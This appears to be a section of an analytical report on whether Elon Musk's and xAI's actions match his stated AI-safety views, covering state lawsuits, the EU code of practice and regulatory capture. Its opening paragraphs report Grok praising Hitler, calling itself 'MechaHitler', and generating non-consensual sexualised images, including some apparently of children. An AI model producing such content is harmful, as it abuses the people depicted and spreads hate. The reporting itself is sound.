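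In July 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, its Grok chatbot praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Savitt alluded to such behaviour at the trial by suggesting that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading something racist does not make the reader racist. That is true of people and may be true of some models, but it was an odd defence of a model that had already posted racist material.

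Around New Year 2026, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs, and many used it on women who had not consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued in 2023, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers, then blocked more kinds of request after governments in several countries intervened.

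None of this threatens civilisation, and Musk could say that he had always worried about something larger. But the abuse was easy to foresee, and blocking it is far simpler than controlling a superintelligence. The scandal is strong evidence against the view that Musk was a careful owner who asked of others only what he did himself. It is weaker evidence against the view that he feared AI in other people's hands, because he could have had that fear while wrongly trusting himself.

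xAI's absence from the Frontier Model Forum also sits awkwardly with Musk's July 2026 proposal for regular safety calls between the leading companies. He said he would set aside his differences with Altman "for the good of the world", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Joining the forum, to which OpenAI already belonged, would have been an easy first step.

The best evidence in xAI's favour is its response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter, which commits developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to regulators. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while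 Meta refused to sign. xAI therefore accepted less than most of its rivals, but the chapter it accepted covers Musk's main concern.

### xAI's lawsuits against three states

xAI has been much less accommodating in American courts. On 29 December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires companies to publish a general summary of their AI training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI said that this "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observed that these were so general that xAI would struggle to show that complying reveals anything valuable.

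Musk had asked since 2017 for governments to have insight into what AI companies were doing. He could reconcile that request with xAI's complaint about trade secrets by saying he meant insight for a regulator, whereas AB 2013 makes the summary public, so rivals can read it. That distinction doesn't answer xAI's other argument, that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing the company to speak.

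How far this argument reaches depends on the test the judges apply:

- Under rational basis review, which California wants, a state needs only a reasonable justification for making a company disclose plain facts.
- The trial court used an intermediate test, under which the state must show a valid interest in the information, and still refused to block the law.
- xAI wants strict scrutiny. The state would need a compelling interest and would have to choose the least restrictive way of serving it, which few laws manage.

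According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the appeal judges apply strict scrutiny, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Opponents of the suit told Transformer that xAI would probably lose. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

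xAI's suit against Colorado, filed on 9 April 2026, bears even more directly on what Musk used to ask for. Colorado's law on AI discrimination required developers to use "reasonable care". xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. SB 1047, which Musk had endorsed 20 months earlier, was also based on a duty of reasonable care. If building a model is protected speech, a law like SB 1047 would be open to a similar challenge. The advance approval he had described to the governors might fare worse, since American courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission before speaking. xAI's theory would make all AI safety laws harder to defend, but some could survive, since a state could still argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling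 interest.

xAI has already won some time. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the court rules on xAI's request to block it, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explained.

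In July xAI sued Minnesota over the first American ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake naked pictures of real people. The company again relied on the First Amendment, and at the time it was facing a class action over images of child abuse that Grok had allegedly generated (Stan, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*).

Someone who fears extinction from AI can consistently oppose all three laws, because none of them is about extinction. The commercial explanation still fits the lawsuits better. Someone who mainly wanted AI regulated would have told his lawyers to avoid arguments that courts could also use to strike down the laws he wanted.

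### Does regulatory capture fit a company that was behind?

In 1971, the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, arguing that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Officials hear mostly from the companies because each company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting. They also depend on the companies for information, and sometimes for their next job.

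Regulatory capture in AI would usually help the leading companies. If a compulsory safety audit cost every developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of sales at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20 percent at one with $100 million. The large company may welcome the audit because it can afford it and a new rival can't. OpenAI's call for licences in 2023, when it was ahead, fits this pattern better than anything Musk proposed. Musk's company xAI was new, so expensive rules would have been another obstacle for it.

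A cap on AI capabilities helps a company that is behind more than it helps the leader. If the leader is 12 months ahead and a rule bars everyone from going beyond the leader's current level for six months, the others could cut the gap to six months. The pause letter proposed this kind of cap. Economists call the tactic raising rivals' costs, and it can work without a friendly regulator as long as the rule hurts competitors more than the company that backs it. SB 1047 does not fit this explanation because it did not cap capabilities.

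Musk may believe in a proposal that would also help his business. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. Musk could have had both motives when he signed the pause letter, and he did not disclose his interests. It is sensible to judge such a rule by what it would do and to ask its supporters to disclose what they stand to gain.

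The closest thing to regulatory capture in Musk's dealings with the government came in April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado, 15 days after the company filed it. Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. But Trump had ordered the department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and his order criticised Colorado's by name, so the department might well have acted without Musk. The department was also trying to remove a rule, whereas a company that captures its regulator usually wants to keep the rules and have them work in its favour.
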